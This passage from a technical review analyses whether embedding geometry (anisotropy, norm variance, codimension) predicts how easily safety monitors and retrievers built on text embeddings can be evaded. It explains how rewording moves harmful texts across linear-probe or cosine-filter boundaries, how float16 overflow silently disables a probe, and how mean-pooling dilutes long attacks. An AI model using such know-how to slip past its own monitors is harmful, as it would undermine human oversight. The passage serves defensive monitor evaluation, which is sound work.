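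Suppose two features have within-class variances of 1 and 0.01, and the class means differ by Δ = (1, 0.2). The optimal weights are w = (1/1, 0.2/0.01) = (1, 20). The class means then differ in score by 1 + 20 × 0.2 = 5, and the variance of the scores within each class is 1 + 400 × 0.01 = 5. The Fisher ratio is 25/(5 + 5) = 2.5, which gives an AUC of Φ(√2.5) = 0.94. With the threshold halfway between the class means, each mean lies 2.5/√401 = 0.125 from the boundary.

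A linear rule that uses the difference of means as its weights has weights (1, 0.2). The class means differ in score by 1.04 and the variance is 1.0004, so the AUC is only 0.77. But each class mean lies 0.51 from the boundary, about four times as far as with the optimal rule. This distance equals ‖Δ‖/2, the largest that any linear rule can achieve here.

The less accurate rule becomes the better one after a fairly small displacement. The table below shows the share of harmful texts each rule misses when an adversary moves every harmful embedding the same distance in the worst direction for that rule.

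| Displacement | Optimal rule | Difference-of-means rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 30% |
| 0.075 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.125 | 50% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 87% | 40% |

Ilyas and colleagues also proved a theorem that comes close to the claim that anisotropy makes classifiers fragile. It gives the amount by which an adversary can increase the model's loss (the negative log-likelihood of the data) when there is a penalty, weighted by a constant C, for moving the data. The increase is Σᵢ[Cσᵢ²/(Cσᵢ² − 1)]² − d, where σᵢ² is the variance along direction i and d is the number of dimensions. For a given total variance, the increase is smallest when all the variances are equal. With C = 200, it is 3.01 for variances of 1 and 0.01, but only 0.04 if both are 0.505.

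This theorem doesn't settle the question for monitors, because its formula includes neither the class means nor a boundary. If the means in the example differed by (1, 0) instead of (1, 0.2), the increase in loss would be the same, but the optimal rule would ignore the second coordinate and the class means would lie 0.5 from its boundary. Low-variance directions make the optimal rule fragile only if the class means also differ along them. Equal variances can make the classes harder to separate. If both variances were 0.505 and Δ were still (1, 0.2), the class means would lie 0.51 from the optimal rule's boundary, but its AUC would fall from 0.94 to 0.84.

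Training can also change the balance between accuracy and margin without changing the embeddings. In a second theorem, Ilyas and colleagues showed that training against displacements finds the same means but replaces Σ with ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²), where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the displacement allowed. In the example, setting 1/λ to 0.1 changes the variances from 1 and 0.01 to 1.19 and 0.14, so the second weight is 1.7 times the first instead of 20 times. The resulting rule has an AUC of 0.83, and the class means lie 0.34 from its boundary. Whitening the embeddings and refitting the optimal rule would not have this effect, because the refitted rule makes the same decisions.

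Experiments on images suggest that real classifiers rely on small but predictive differences. Ilyas and colleagues made changes too small for people to notice to the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The changes caused a trained classifier to assign each image to a randomly chosen class. They then labelled each image with that class and trained a new classifier on the result. The labels look wrong to a person, yet the new classifier got 63.3% of the unaltered test images right, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% by chance. The tiny changes must therefore have carried real information about the classes. Experiments would be needed to find out whether harmful and safe texts differ in the same way along low-variance directions of an embedding space, because this can't be derived from the theoretical model.

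### Data near low-dimensional surfaces

In the extreme case of low variance, the data don't vary at all in some directions. Suppose all embeddings lie in a flat subspace, and split the weight vector into a part w₁ inside the subspace and a part w₂ perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part has no effect on the score s of any real embedding, but it can change the score of an embedding that is moved out of the subspace. The margin is |s|/√(‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖²), so if w₁ has length 1 and w₂ has length 3, the margin is about a third of what it would be without w₂, even though accuracy on unaltered data is the same.

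Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, developed this idea for curved surfaces. A surface's codimension is the number of dimensions it lacks relative to the space around it, so a two-dimensional surface in a 768-dimensional space has a codimension of 766. They assume that each class lies on its own surface and that an adversary can move any point on it by up to ε in any direction. To be robust, a classifier must be right everywhere in a tube of radius ε around each surface. The tube has the full dimension of the space, but the training data come only from the surface at its centre. A classifier can therefore label all the training data correctly and still misclassify points very close to them.

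They also proved that nearest-neighbour classifiers can be robust with far fewer examples than a common form of adversarial training needs, in which a model is taught to be correct in small balls around its training points. The proof concerns a classifier that stores examples of every class and picks the closest. Similarity filters also use nearest neighbours, but they store only harmful examples and apply a fixed threshold, so the proof does not directly apply to them.

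High codimension makes a classifier fragile only if the weights also have a perpendicular part. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, discuss an earlier model by Melamed and colleagues in which this part is left over from the random initial weights, and point out that it disappears if training runs to convergence. A linear probe trained with a penalty on large weights also has no perpendicular part, because one would add to the penalty without improving the fit.

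Haldar and colleagues therefore proposed a different source. In their model, the data form clusters of intrinsic dimension d in a space of ambient dimension D, and each cluster has a small random shift that extends into the extra dimensions. The shifts help to identify the clusters, so a network learns to use them. The theorem assumes a two-layer network trained to convergence and clusters with nearly perpendicular means, and it gives upper limits on the displacement an adversary needs. As the gap D − d grows, the largest change needed in any single coordinate tends to zero. The limit on the displacement's Euclidean length, which is the length that matters for a linear monitor's margin, falls only to a constant.

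Haldar and colleagues' experiments on images agree with the theory. Adding a plain grey border to images of handwritten digits raises the ambient dimension without adding information, and classifiers trained on the bordered images were easier to fool. The Euclidean displacement needed to fool them fell at first and then levelled off. They also trained classifiers to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. As the resolution increased, the ambient dimension rose from 12,288 to 307,200, the estimated intrinsic dimension hardly changed, and the classifiers became more vulnerable.

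*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that codimension can't be the full explanation, because adversarial examples also exist on the data surface itself. The paper instead links robustness to the dimension of what it calls the perceptual manifold, roughly the set of inputs that the model treats as belonging to a class. Neither the ambient dimension nor the dimension of the data correlated with robustness in the same way. If that is right, the relevant dimension depends on the trained classifier and can't be measured from the data alone.

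### How vulnerability relates to test error

In one idealised setting, a classifier's accuracy on clean inputs limits how robust it can be. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proved this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, for two classes spread evenly over concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3. If a model misclassifies a share q of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(1 − q)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. The bound holds regardless of the model's architecture or training.

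The proof uses the fact that, among all error regions of a given size on a sphere, a cap around a pole is the farthest from the other points on average. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a cap that covers 1% of the surface must reach almost to the equator. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives an average distance of about 2.33/√500 = 0.10. To double that distance, a model would have to reduce its error rate to about 1 in 600,000.

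Actual networks came close to the bound. One made no errors on 20 million random points in 500 dimensions, yet the nearest errors that the researchers could find were on average 0.18 away from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

The bound depends on the data being spread equally in all directions. Gilmer and colleagues showed how much this matters using MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits whose variance is concentrated in relatively few directions. They constructed two hypothetical error regions, each consisting of everything beyond a flat boundary. The first boundary cut across the direction of greatest variance. Its region contained 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to the region was about 6.5. The second boundary cut across a low-variance direction, and its region contained only 0.01% of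 the images but was nearly eighty times closer, at an average distance of 0.084.

Real networks on MNIST also departed from the pattern. An ordinary network had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance of 1.3, while one trained to resist adversarial examples had a higher error rate, 1.4%, but a larger average distance, about 5. In an evenly spread space, then, clean accuracy limits robustness so tightly that a geometric measure could add little. Anisotropy loosens that limit and makes the boundary's direction matter, but a measure of anisotropy doesn't include that direction.

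Later theorems cover more general data than the spheres. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reviews one by Shafahi and colleagues for inputs in a unit hypercube. If the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, a random member of that class is either misclassified or within a distance ε of an adversarial example, with probability at least 1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε), where U is the class's highest probability density. For ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3% if U is 1. If U is 1,000, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

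Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes are in the second situation. They compared the same images at different resolutions and found that the share of the space a class occupies shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows, so U becomes enormous. Adversarial examples still became easier to construct at higher resolutions. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks. Texts about one kind of harm probably also occupy a small part of an embedding space, so these theorems are unlikely to guarantee anything about monitors.

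### What a shared mean does to cosine thresholds

A mean vector shared by an encoder's embeddings raises the cosines that similarity filters use, and its length varies widely between encoders. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, examined five encoders in detail and found lengths from 0.19 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to 0.85 for e5-large-instruct. Squaring these lengths gives average cosines between embeddings of 0.04 and 0.72.

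Let c be the projection of a unit-length embedding on the direction of the mean. The rest of the embedding is perpendicular to the mean and has length √(1 − c²). If c is the same for every text, the cosine of two embeddings u and v is cos(u, v) = c² + (1 − c²)ρ, where ρ is the cosine between their perpendicular parts. Subtracting the mean and rescaling to length one replaces cos(u, v) with ρ = (cos(u, v) − c²)/(1 − c²). This preserves the order of the cosines, so with c = 0.85, a filter with a threshold of 0.90 on the original cosines flags exactly the same texts as one with a threshold of 0.64 on the corrected cosines, whether or not the texts have been reworded.

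If the operator resets the threshold, a shared mean can therefore affect a filter's decisions only when texts have unequal projections onto the mean direction. If u and v have projections c and c′, their cosine is cc′ + √(1 − c²)√(1 − c′²)·ρ, where ρ is their cosine after the mean direction is removed. Suppose a stored harmful example has a projection of 0.85, a reworded version has a projection of 0.70 and ρ = 0.6 with the stored example, and a harmless text has a projection of 0.95 and ρ = 0.3. Their cosines with the stored example are 0.82 for the reworded version and 0.86 for the harmless text, so any threshold that catches the harmful text also flags the harmless one. Removing the mean direction changes the scores to 0.6 and 0.3, which a threshold of 0.5 separates. But if harmful texts tend to have unusual projections, removing the mean direction discards a useful signal.

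A linear probe doesn't have this problem, because its offset absorbs the shared mean and every margin stays as it was.

Ren and colleagues tested the effect of removing the mean direction from embeddings and rescaling them, using a general benchmark that covers tasks such as retrieval and classification but not resistance to evasion. The average score rose by 0.62 percentage points for e5-large-instruct and fell by 0.05 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Across 38 encoders, classification gains were more consistent for those with longer mean vectors (correlation 0.72), but they had deliberately added such encoders after seeing early results. Texts' projections onto the mean direction evidently vary, but this has little effect on ordinary accuracy. It could matter more under attack if rewording a text changes its projection, which these tests did not measure.

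### Reachable displacements

The margins and bounds above allow an embedding to move freely, at least within some surface or subspace. But text consists of discrete tokens, so most points in the space correspond to no text, and only displacements that a change in the text can produce matter for a monitor.

*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting mismatch the embedding gap. It studies methods for proving that a classifier gives the same answer throughout a region around a sentence's embedding. One of its tasks was to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Like many monitors, the classifier for this task works on sentence embeddings, though it doesn't detect harm. Usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region corresponded to valid sentences. Small balls around an embedding were easy to verify but contained few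 rewordings of the sentence, and enlarging them to include more made verification harder.

Casadio and colleagues got better results on both counts with regions built from actual rewordings. They changed characters, words or whole sentences, embedded the results, and fitted a rotated box around them. They then compared volumes and found that both the size and the shape of the boxes contributed to the improvement. Rewordings thus move embeddings more in some directions than in others, and a margin that is the same in every direction can't reflect this.

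Which of two monitors is more robust can depend on the direction of these movements. If the embedding can move only within a subspace, the distance to the boundary is the score divided by the length of w's projection onto that subspace. In the two-Gaussian example, suppose rewording changes only the first coordinate. The average harmful text must then move 2.5 to cross the optimal rule's boundary, but only 0.52 to cross that of the difference-of-means rule. If rewording changes only the second coordinate, the distances are 0.125 and 2.6. The optimal rule is almost five times as robust as the difference-of-means rule in the first case but only about a twentieth as robust in the second, although the embeddings of unaltered text are the same in both.

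The changes an attacker can make to an embedding don't have to be small, either. Theories about images assume changes too small for people to notice, but a rewritten harmful request only has to remain useful to the person who sends it. It can be translated, disguised or buried in other material, and its embedding may end up far from where it started. Let E(t) be the embedding of a harmful text t whose score is s. The text can evade a linear monitor if and only if some version t′ that still serves its purpose satisfies w·(E(t) − E(t′)) ≥ s. This condition depends on both the boundary and the set of possible rewrites. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) includes both in a general definition, where robustness depends on the boundary, the data, how changes are measured, and the paths a change can take. In that framework, even the margin captures only one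 aspect of robustness.

Average cosine similarity and IsoScore measure neither a monitor's margins nor how far rewording moves a text's embedding. Both are computed only from the embeddings of ordinary texts, so they are identical for any two monitors that share an encoder, even if one monitor is much more fragile. They could still predict differences between encoders if, in practice, anisotropic encoders tended to produce smaller margins relative to the movements that rewording causes. The ratio of margin to movement would be a more direct predictor. An operator could estimate it before any attack by rewording known harmful texts and comparing the changes in score with the original scores, but the estimate would cover only the kinds of rewording in the sample.

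## Vector length and norm variance

Rewording a text can change the length of its embedding as well as its direction. Some decision rules depend on length, although average cosine similarity ignores it. Norm variance is the variance of the lengths ‖z‖ over a collection of texts. The four embeddings used earlier, (3, 4), (4, 3), (5, 5) and (2, 2), have lengths of 5, 5, 7.07 and 2.83, so their norm variance is 2.25. Doubling every vector would quadruple the norm variance even though the texts are the same. A fair comparison between encoders therefore uses the standard deviation divided by the mean length, which here is 1.50/4.97 = 0.30.

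### How length enters each decision rule

The dot product of a new embedding z and a stored example e is ‖z‖‖e‖cos(z, e), so the score scales with both lengths. Cosine similarity removes this effect by dividing by both lengths. A linear probe computes w·z + b = ‖w‖‖z‖cos(w, z) + b, so the length of z scales the first term but not the offset b. The table shows one embedding at three lengths, with a stored example of (0.6, 0.8) and the probe from the previous section, w = (3, 4) and b = −10.

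| Embedding | Length | Dot product | Cosine | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.5) | 1.80 | 1.8 | 0.998 | −1 |
| (2, 3) | 3.61 | 3.6 | 0.998 | 8 |
| (4, 6) | 7.21 | 7.2 | 0.998 | 26 |

The probe flags (2, 3) but misses the same vector at half the length. It flags a text when cos(w, z) is greater than −b/(‖w‖‖z‖), which here is 2/‖z‖, so it acts as a cosine filter whose threshold rises as the embedding gets shorter. It never flags an embedding shorter than 2, whatever its direction. With an offset of zero, length would not affect the decision. One probe can therefore be sensitive to length while another on the same encoder is not, although the norm variance is the same for both. Standardising each coordinate before training, as Khatri did, does not remove the dependence, because the resulting rule is still linear in z.

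Feng and Watanabe (2026) prove in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* that when a retriever ranks documents for one query, the length of the query's embedding cannot change the order, because it multiplies every score equally. A monitor compares its score with a fixed threshold, so under a dot product the length of the incoming text's embedding does matter.

If vector length is unrelated to harm, its variation adds noise to a filter that uses dot products. Suppose harmful texts have an average cosine of 0.8 with a stored example and safe texts 0.6, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. A cosine filter then has an AUC of 0.998. If the filter uses dot products instead, and lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of 30% of their mean, the AUC falls to about 0.74. But the filter's accuracy on unaltered text already reflects this loss, so norm variance would improve a forecast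 of how easily the filter fails only if it also indicated how much rewording changes lengths.

### What length encodes

Vector length is best understood in older, fixed word embeddings. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, compared the squared length of each word's vector with the word's information gain, KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) log[p(w′|w)/p(w′)]. Information gain measures how much seeing a word w changes the probabilities of the words w′ around it. It is 0.04 for "the" and reaches 10 or 11 for very specialised words. Among words that occurred more than 1,000 times, the relationship between squared length and information gain was close to linear, with an R² of 0.831.

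The explanation lies in how the model predicts neighbouring words. It gives a neighbouring word w′ a probability proportional to q(w′)exp(u·v), where q(w′) is a baseline probability, u is the vector of the observed word and v is the context vector of w′. At the average vector ū, the prediction is close to the overall word distribution. As u moves away from ū, the prediction diverges from that distribution, and for small movements the KL divergence satisfies 2KL ≈ (u − ū)ᵀG(u − ū), where G is the covariance matrix of the context vectors. A language model's last layer has the same form, with the hidden state as u, and Oyama and colleagues found a similar but looser relationship in models such as RoBERTa and Llama 2. However, those tests used squared distance from a reference vector instead of raw length, and the two can differ a lot when the mean lies far from the origin, as it does in GPT-2.

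Rare words, however, have higher information gain partly because a finite corpus contains too few examples of them. Oyama and colleagues still found this effect after shuffling the corpus, which destroys all real information about neighbouring words. When they corrected for this effect, the AUC for separating proper nouns from verbs by squared length rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

In BERT, frequency has the opposite effect. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala, 2023) averaged each word's final-layer vectors over its contexts and found that frequent words had longer averages. The correlation between length and log frequency was 0.38 for most words and 0.17 for stop words such as "the". An operator therefore needs to check the encoder before assuming that a long vector means an informative text.

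Pooling makes the length of an embedding depend on the length of the text. A theorem in *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) implies that the average of k unit-length sentence vectors has length √(1 − C(k − 1)/k), where C is the average cosine distance between the sentences. Longer and more varied texts therefore get shorter embeddings. If C is 0.5, for example, the average of two sentence vectors has length 0.87 and the average of ten has length 0.74. The effect is smaller in an anisotropic encoder, whose vectors are crowded together. If the average cosine similarity between sentences is 0.8, the length can't fall below √0.8 ≈ 0.89, so an anisotropic encoder can have a lower norm variance than a well-spread one.

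### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

In many language models, a few coordinates account for most of a vector's length. Timkey and van Schijndel found that one coordinate in XLNet's last layer had a mean of 180, while the other 767 had a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77. That coordinate supplies almost 99% of the squared length. Doubling all the others would make the vector only about 2% longer, so its length carries almost no information about them. Outlier coordinates like this one correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation.

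Massive activations are a separate phenomenon, confined to a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines them as values above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The massive activations appeared in only two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. They stayed nearly constant from one text to another, and none were in coordinates that met a standard definition of outlier features.

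Even an activation with a constant value can make the length of a pooled embedding depend on the number of tokens. In an average over 100 tokens, an activation of 2,622 on the first token adds about 26 to its coordinate, and over 1,000 tokens it adds about 2.6. If the other 4,095 coordinates have a typical size of 0.2, they contribute a length of about 13, so this one activation makes the shorter text's embedding more than twice as long as the longer text's. A trained probe can give the coordinate almost no weight, but a dot product or cosine with stored examples includes it in full.

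A monitor can drop such coordinates from its copy of the embedding. Changing them inside the model is riskier. When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%, but replacing them with their means did no harm. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. Zeroing raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.07 to 6,249 in LLaMA-3.2-1B but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B. They found no clear way to tell in advance which models depend on these values.

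Very large activations can disable a monitor even without an attack. The float16 format can't represent numbers above 65,504, and Owen and colleagues report that activations in Gemma-3 models exceed this limit. When Khatri ran Gemma-3-4B in float16, every hidden state at the three deeper layers examined was NaN ("not a number"). Only an early layer, after block 3 of 34, gave usable activations for prompts. Comparisons with NaN normally return false, so a probe that flags scores above a threshold would let every text through without an error message. The model worked in bfloat16, another 16-bit format with a wider range.

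In Khatri's tests of batch size and precision, as long as values did not overflow, an activation's length was nearly unrelated to how far it moved as a proportion of that length (median R² of 0.05). Longer vectors therefore moved further in absolute terms, but by about the same proportion. This is evidence against length as a predictor of numerical fragility, though the tests did not use safety tasks.

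### The Contriever result

Li and colleagues, with full access to eight retrieval models, added manipulated documents to the collections the models searched. They measured the share of unseen test queries for which at least one manipulated document reached the top 20 results. For Contriever, the only model that scored documents by dot product, the share was 49% to 99.5%, depending on the dataset and the number of documents added. For the seven models that used cosine similarity, it was 0% to 55%. Citing earlier work, Li and colleagues link Contriever's vulnerability to inflated vector lengths, which can raise dot-product scores.

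This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the scoring rule from other differences between the models. Contriever was also the oldest model, from January 2022, and the smallest, with 110 million parameters. The highest figure among the others, 55%, was for the next smallest, BGE-M3, and within one model family smaller versions were generally easier to manipulate. Contriever also lost the most retrieval quality when queries contained spelling mistakes, about 42% on one dataset. That weakness must have another source, because the length of a query's vector can't change a ranking. Li and colleagues did not report scoring Contriever's embeddings by cosine under the same attack, which would have separated the effect of the scoring rule from that of the model.

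The result is also limited evidence about evasion, because someone manipulating a retriever wants a high score, whereas someone evading a monitor wants a low one. In a dot-product filter, when the cosine is positive, a longer embedding is more likely to raise an alarm, so the texts at risk of being missed are those with short embeddings. Contriever's vulnerability doesn't show whether a harmful text can be reworded to make its embedding much shorter.

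### Normalisation as a remedy

Rescaling every embedding to length one reduces norm variance to zero. Cosine filters do this implicitly, and Reflex-Guard's classifiers also receive embeddings of length one. An adversary therefore can't change these monitors' scores by changing only an embedding's length.

The original length may still matter indirectly, because the same displacement turns a short vector further than a long one. A perpendicular movement of 1 turns a vector of length 5 by 11 degrees and one of length 2.83 by 19 degrees. Raw norm variance could therefore predict which texts are fragile even under a cosine rule, if rewording moves short and long embeddings by similar absolute distances. Numerical noise grows with length, so it does not meet this condition.

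Normalisation also leaves some effects of word frequency and text length in place, because both affect a vector's direction as well as its length. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports that cosines between BERT embeddings understate the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgements. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and normalised their embeddings. Increasing the length from 10 to 150 words raised the average cosine from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa, a plain language model, and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, an encoder trained for similarity. With mpnet, another similarity encoder, the average stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. A cosine threshold set on short prompts could therefore cause many false alarms on long ones with some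 encoders and work well with others.

Outlier dimensions also survive normalisation, because it divides every coordinate by the same number. Timkey and van Schijndel standardised each coordinate separately, which brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity. Normalisation also can't undo the dilution that made Kramár and colleagues' mean-pooled probe miss long attacks. If one sentence in a hundred is harmful, averaging reduces its contribution a hundredfold. If the sentence vectors have unit length and an average pairwise cosine of 0.5, rescaling their mean to unit length would increase that contribution by a factor of only about 1.4.

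Vector length, which normalisation discards, can be useful for retrieval. Feng and Watanabe fine-tuned Contriever for retrieval with several scoring rules. Switching from cosine to a rule that normalises the query but keeps the document's length raised the score on a benchmark of reasoning-heavy questions from 7.4 to 12.7 out of 100. On data similar to the training set, the score rose only from 57.0 to 57.5. Keeping length can also hurt retrieval. When they trained a small Qwen3 language model with no earlier retrieval training, replacing cosine with a dot product, which keeps both lengths, cut the average score on a standard set of retrieval benchmarks from 42.6 to 15.4.

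Whether normalisation would hurt a safety monitor depends on whether harmful and safe texts differ in vector length. In Feng and Watanabe's retrieval experiments, the gap in vector length between relevant and irrelevant documents, relative to the spread, correlated with the benefit of keeping length (0.57 for Contriever and 0.68 for another retriever). An operator could run a similar check by computing the AUC of vector length alone on labelled texts. An AUC near 0.5 would suggest that normalisation does little harm, although length might still help in combination with direction. A higher AUC would be inconclusive, because vector length may only reflect how long or varied the harmful examples happened to be, which an adversary can change.

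No published study appears to have tested whether norm variance predicts the evasion rate of safety monitors. Li and colleagues list the distribution of lengths as part of embedding geometry but did not test it as a predictor, and they left Contriever out of their correlations because of its lengths. In work closer to monitoring, *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, Mashaido and Das (2026) studied detectors of prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in a model's input. They found that the embeddings of disguised prompts partly overlapped with those of clean prompts even though the detectors classified well. The disguised prompts had a high variance within their class (3.33 ± 6.23), but that figure combines differences in direction and length. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) tested frozen safety classifiers on embeddings shifted by increasing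 amounts, but did not vary the spread of lengths. A direct test would train the same monitor on raw and on normalised embeddings from several encoders, and check whether the gap in evasion rate grows with norm variance.

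## Comparisons across encoders

The simplest way to test whether geometry predicts fragility is to measure the geometry of several trained encoders, alter the texts, and see which encoders' performance drops most. The study closest to this test examined retrieval models. Two others add evidence from steering experiments and image classifiers, but none of the three tested a safety monitor.

### Seven retrievers

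Li and colleagues altered search queries by misspelling one keyword, swapping two words, replacing a word with a synonym, paraphrasing the whole query, or removing function words such as "the". The queries came from four collections: MS MARCO (web searches, six words long on average), NQ (factual questions, nine words), FiQA (financial questions, eleven words) and HotpotQA (questions that need more than one document, eighteen words). They measured each model's loss as the relative drop in nDCG@10, a score that is high when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. A fall from 40 to 30 is therefore a 25% loss. A separate test measured how often manipulated documents reached the top 20 results.

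On MS MARCO, synonyms lowered every model's score by 22% to 27%, and paraphrases lowered it by 13% to 20%. The effect of misspellings varied more between models. Three general-purpose encoders built on large language models (Qwen3, Linq and GTE) lost 6% to 12%, while BGE-M3, a smaller and older design, lost about 17%. DIVER and ReasonEmbed, which their developers trained for reasoning-heavy questions, lost about 27%. On HotpotQA, paraphrasing lowered scores by only about 3%, probably because changing a few words matters less in a long query.

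To measure geometry, Li and colleagues computed the average cosine of 100,000 random pairs of document embeddings from each collection, and the IsoScore of 100,000 embeddings. They excluded Contriever because its dot-product scores are higher for longer vectors, leaving seven encoders. The table shows Pearson correlations between average cosine and loss on three of the collections, with 95% intervals calculated from the number of encoders. A dash means the paper reports no significant correlation.

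| Change | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 0.92 (0.54 to 0.99) | 0.91 (0.50 to 0.99) | 0.75 (−0.01 to 0.96) |
| Synonym | 0.85 (0.27 to 0.98) | 0.97 (0.80 to 1.00) | 0.71 (−0.09 to 0.95) |
| Swapped words | – | 0.92 (0.54 to 0.99) | – |
| Function words removed | – | – | – |
| Paraphrase | – | – | 0.79 (0.09 to 0.97) |
| Manipulated documents | – | 0.91 (0.50 to 0.99) | – |

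Encoders with crowded embeddings tended to lose more when a query's surface form changed. Losses under paraphrase showed no consistent pattern. Li and colleagues treat the one significant correlation for paraphrase as exploratory because it did not recur in the other two collections.

IsoScore predicted little. Its correlations with the query changes were weak and varied in sign. With manipulated documents, the correlations were 0.65 on NQ, 0.62 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on MS MARCO, none of them significant. A higher IsoScore means more even variance, so one would expect negative correlations if uneven variance made encoders fragile.

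Li and colleagues also tried the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector, averaged over a model's layers. A model that stretches its inputs less should react less to small changes. The measure did not correlate significantly with misspelling (0.35, 0.47 and 0.21 on the three collections) or with manipulated documents (0.01, 0.39 and −0.04). The theory behind it assumes small continuous changes to the input, but a misspelling replaces whole tokens. Other parts of the network also rescale the vectors between layers.

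Two security studies of retrieval, *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2025) and *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), also found that, across the encoders they compared, those with a high average cosine similarity were easier to manipulate. Neither study tested whether anisotropy is the cause.

### How much seven encoders can show

The intervals in the table are wide because the sample has only seven encoders. The usual calculation converts the correlation r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n encoders. For r = 0.91, z is 1.53 and the standard error is 1/√4 = 0.5. The 95% interval for z therefore runs from 0.55 to 2.51, which corresponds to correlations from 0.50 to 0.99. Squaring these correlations shows that average cosine could account for anywhere from 25% to 97% of the variation in loss.

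Raising the lower end of that interval to 0.8 would take about 24 encoders. Parupudi compared nearly that many. Across those nineteen encoders, the share of variance in the largest coordinate had a correlation of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 0.98) with the benefit of replacing cosine with another measure. Geometry can therefore predict some properties of encoders quite precisely, but that study measured performance on unaltered text.

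Testing two measures of isotropy against six outcomes on three collections gives 36 correlations, of which about two would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Li and colleagues report seven significant correlations, all for average cosine. That is more than chance would usually produce if the tests were independent, but they reuse the same seven encoders, and an encoder that handles misspelling badly on one collection probably does so on the others. A strict correction divides the 5% level by 36, for a threshold of 0.0014. Only the correlation of 0.97 (p = 0.0003) passes, and the next highest is 0.92 (p = 0.003). This correction is too severe when tests overlap, so failing it is not evidence that the other correlations are false.

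The correlation that passes, for synonyms on MS MARCO, is also the least useful for choosing an encoder. Average cosine ranked the models by loss almost perfectly, but the losses ranged only from 22% to 27%.

The seven encoders fell into two groups on MS MARCO. With 50 manipulated documents in the collection, at least one reached the top 20 for 6% to 10% of queries with BGE-M3, DIVER and ReasonEmbed, and for less than 1% with the other four. A correlation between average cosine and this outcome mostly reflects whether those three encoders have higher average cosines than the rest. If average cosine were unrelated to the outcome, those three would still have the three highest values by chance one time in 35.

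Even the count of seven overstates the evidence, because the formula for the interval assumes that each encoder is an independent draw from a larger population, and the encoders are related. ReasonEmbed is built on a Qwen3 model, and GTE is built on Qwen2, the predecessor of Qwen3.

Measures meant to predict generalisation, meaning how well a trained network performs on new data, have had the same problem. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, noted that most such measures had been proposed on the basis of a few models. They trained more than 10,000 image networks with systematically varied training settings, tested over 40 measures, and found that some failed badly. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) then examined 24 measures in each setting separately. Every measure had at least one setting in which it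 always predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation, and averages had hidden some of these failures. No comparable study has tested average cosine similarity as a predictor of fragility.

### Training, size and clean accuracy

Even if the correlations are real, average cosine would help an operator only if it added information beyond clean accuracy, which is easy to measure. On MS MARCO, clean accuracy appears to predict the loss from misspelling about as well as average cosine does. The three encoders that lost 6% to 12% had clean scores of 43.7 to 46.0. BGE-M3, which lost 17%, scored 38.4, while DIVER and ReasonEmbed, which lost 27%, scored 31.4 and 32.3. Across these six encoders, the correlation between clean score and loss is between about −0.93 and −0.99, depending on the exact losses of the first three.

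That calculation leaves out ReasonIR, whose loss the paper shows only in a plot. Its clean score was 32.2, so a loss of only 10% would weaken the correlation to about −0.74. The sample is small enough for one encoder to change the result this much. With manipulated documents on MS MARCO, the correlation between clean score and vulnerability is −0.67 for all seven encoders and −0.97 without ReasonIR.

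Encoders with lower clean scores show larger percentage losses partly because the same drop in points is a larger share of a lower score. A four-point drop is 8.7% of GTE's clean score of 46.0 but 12.7% of DIVER's 31.4. But DIVER also lost more points. Its 27% loss is 8.5 points, while the general-purpose encoders lost at most about 5.5.

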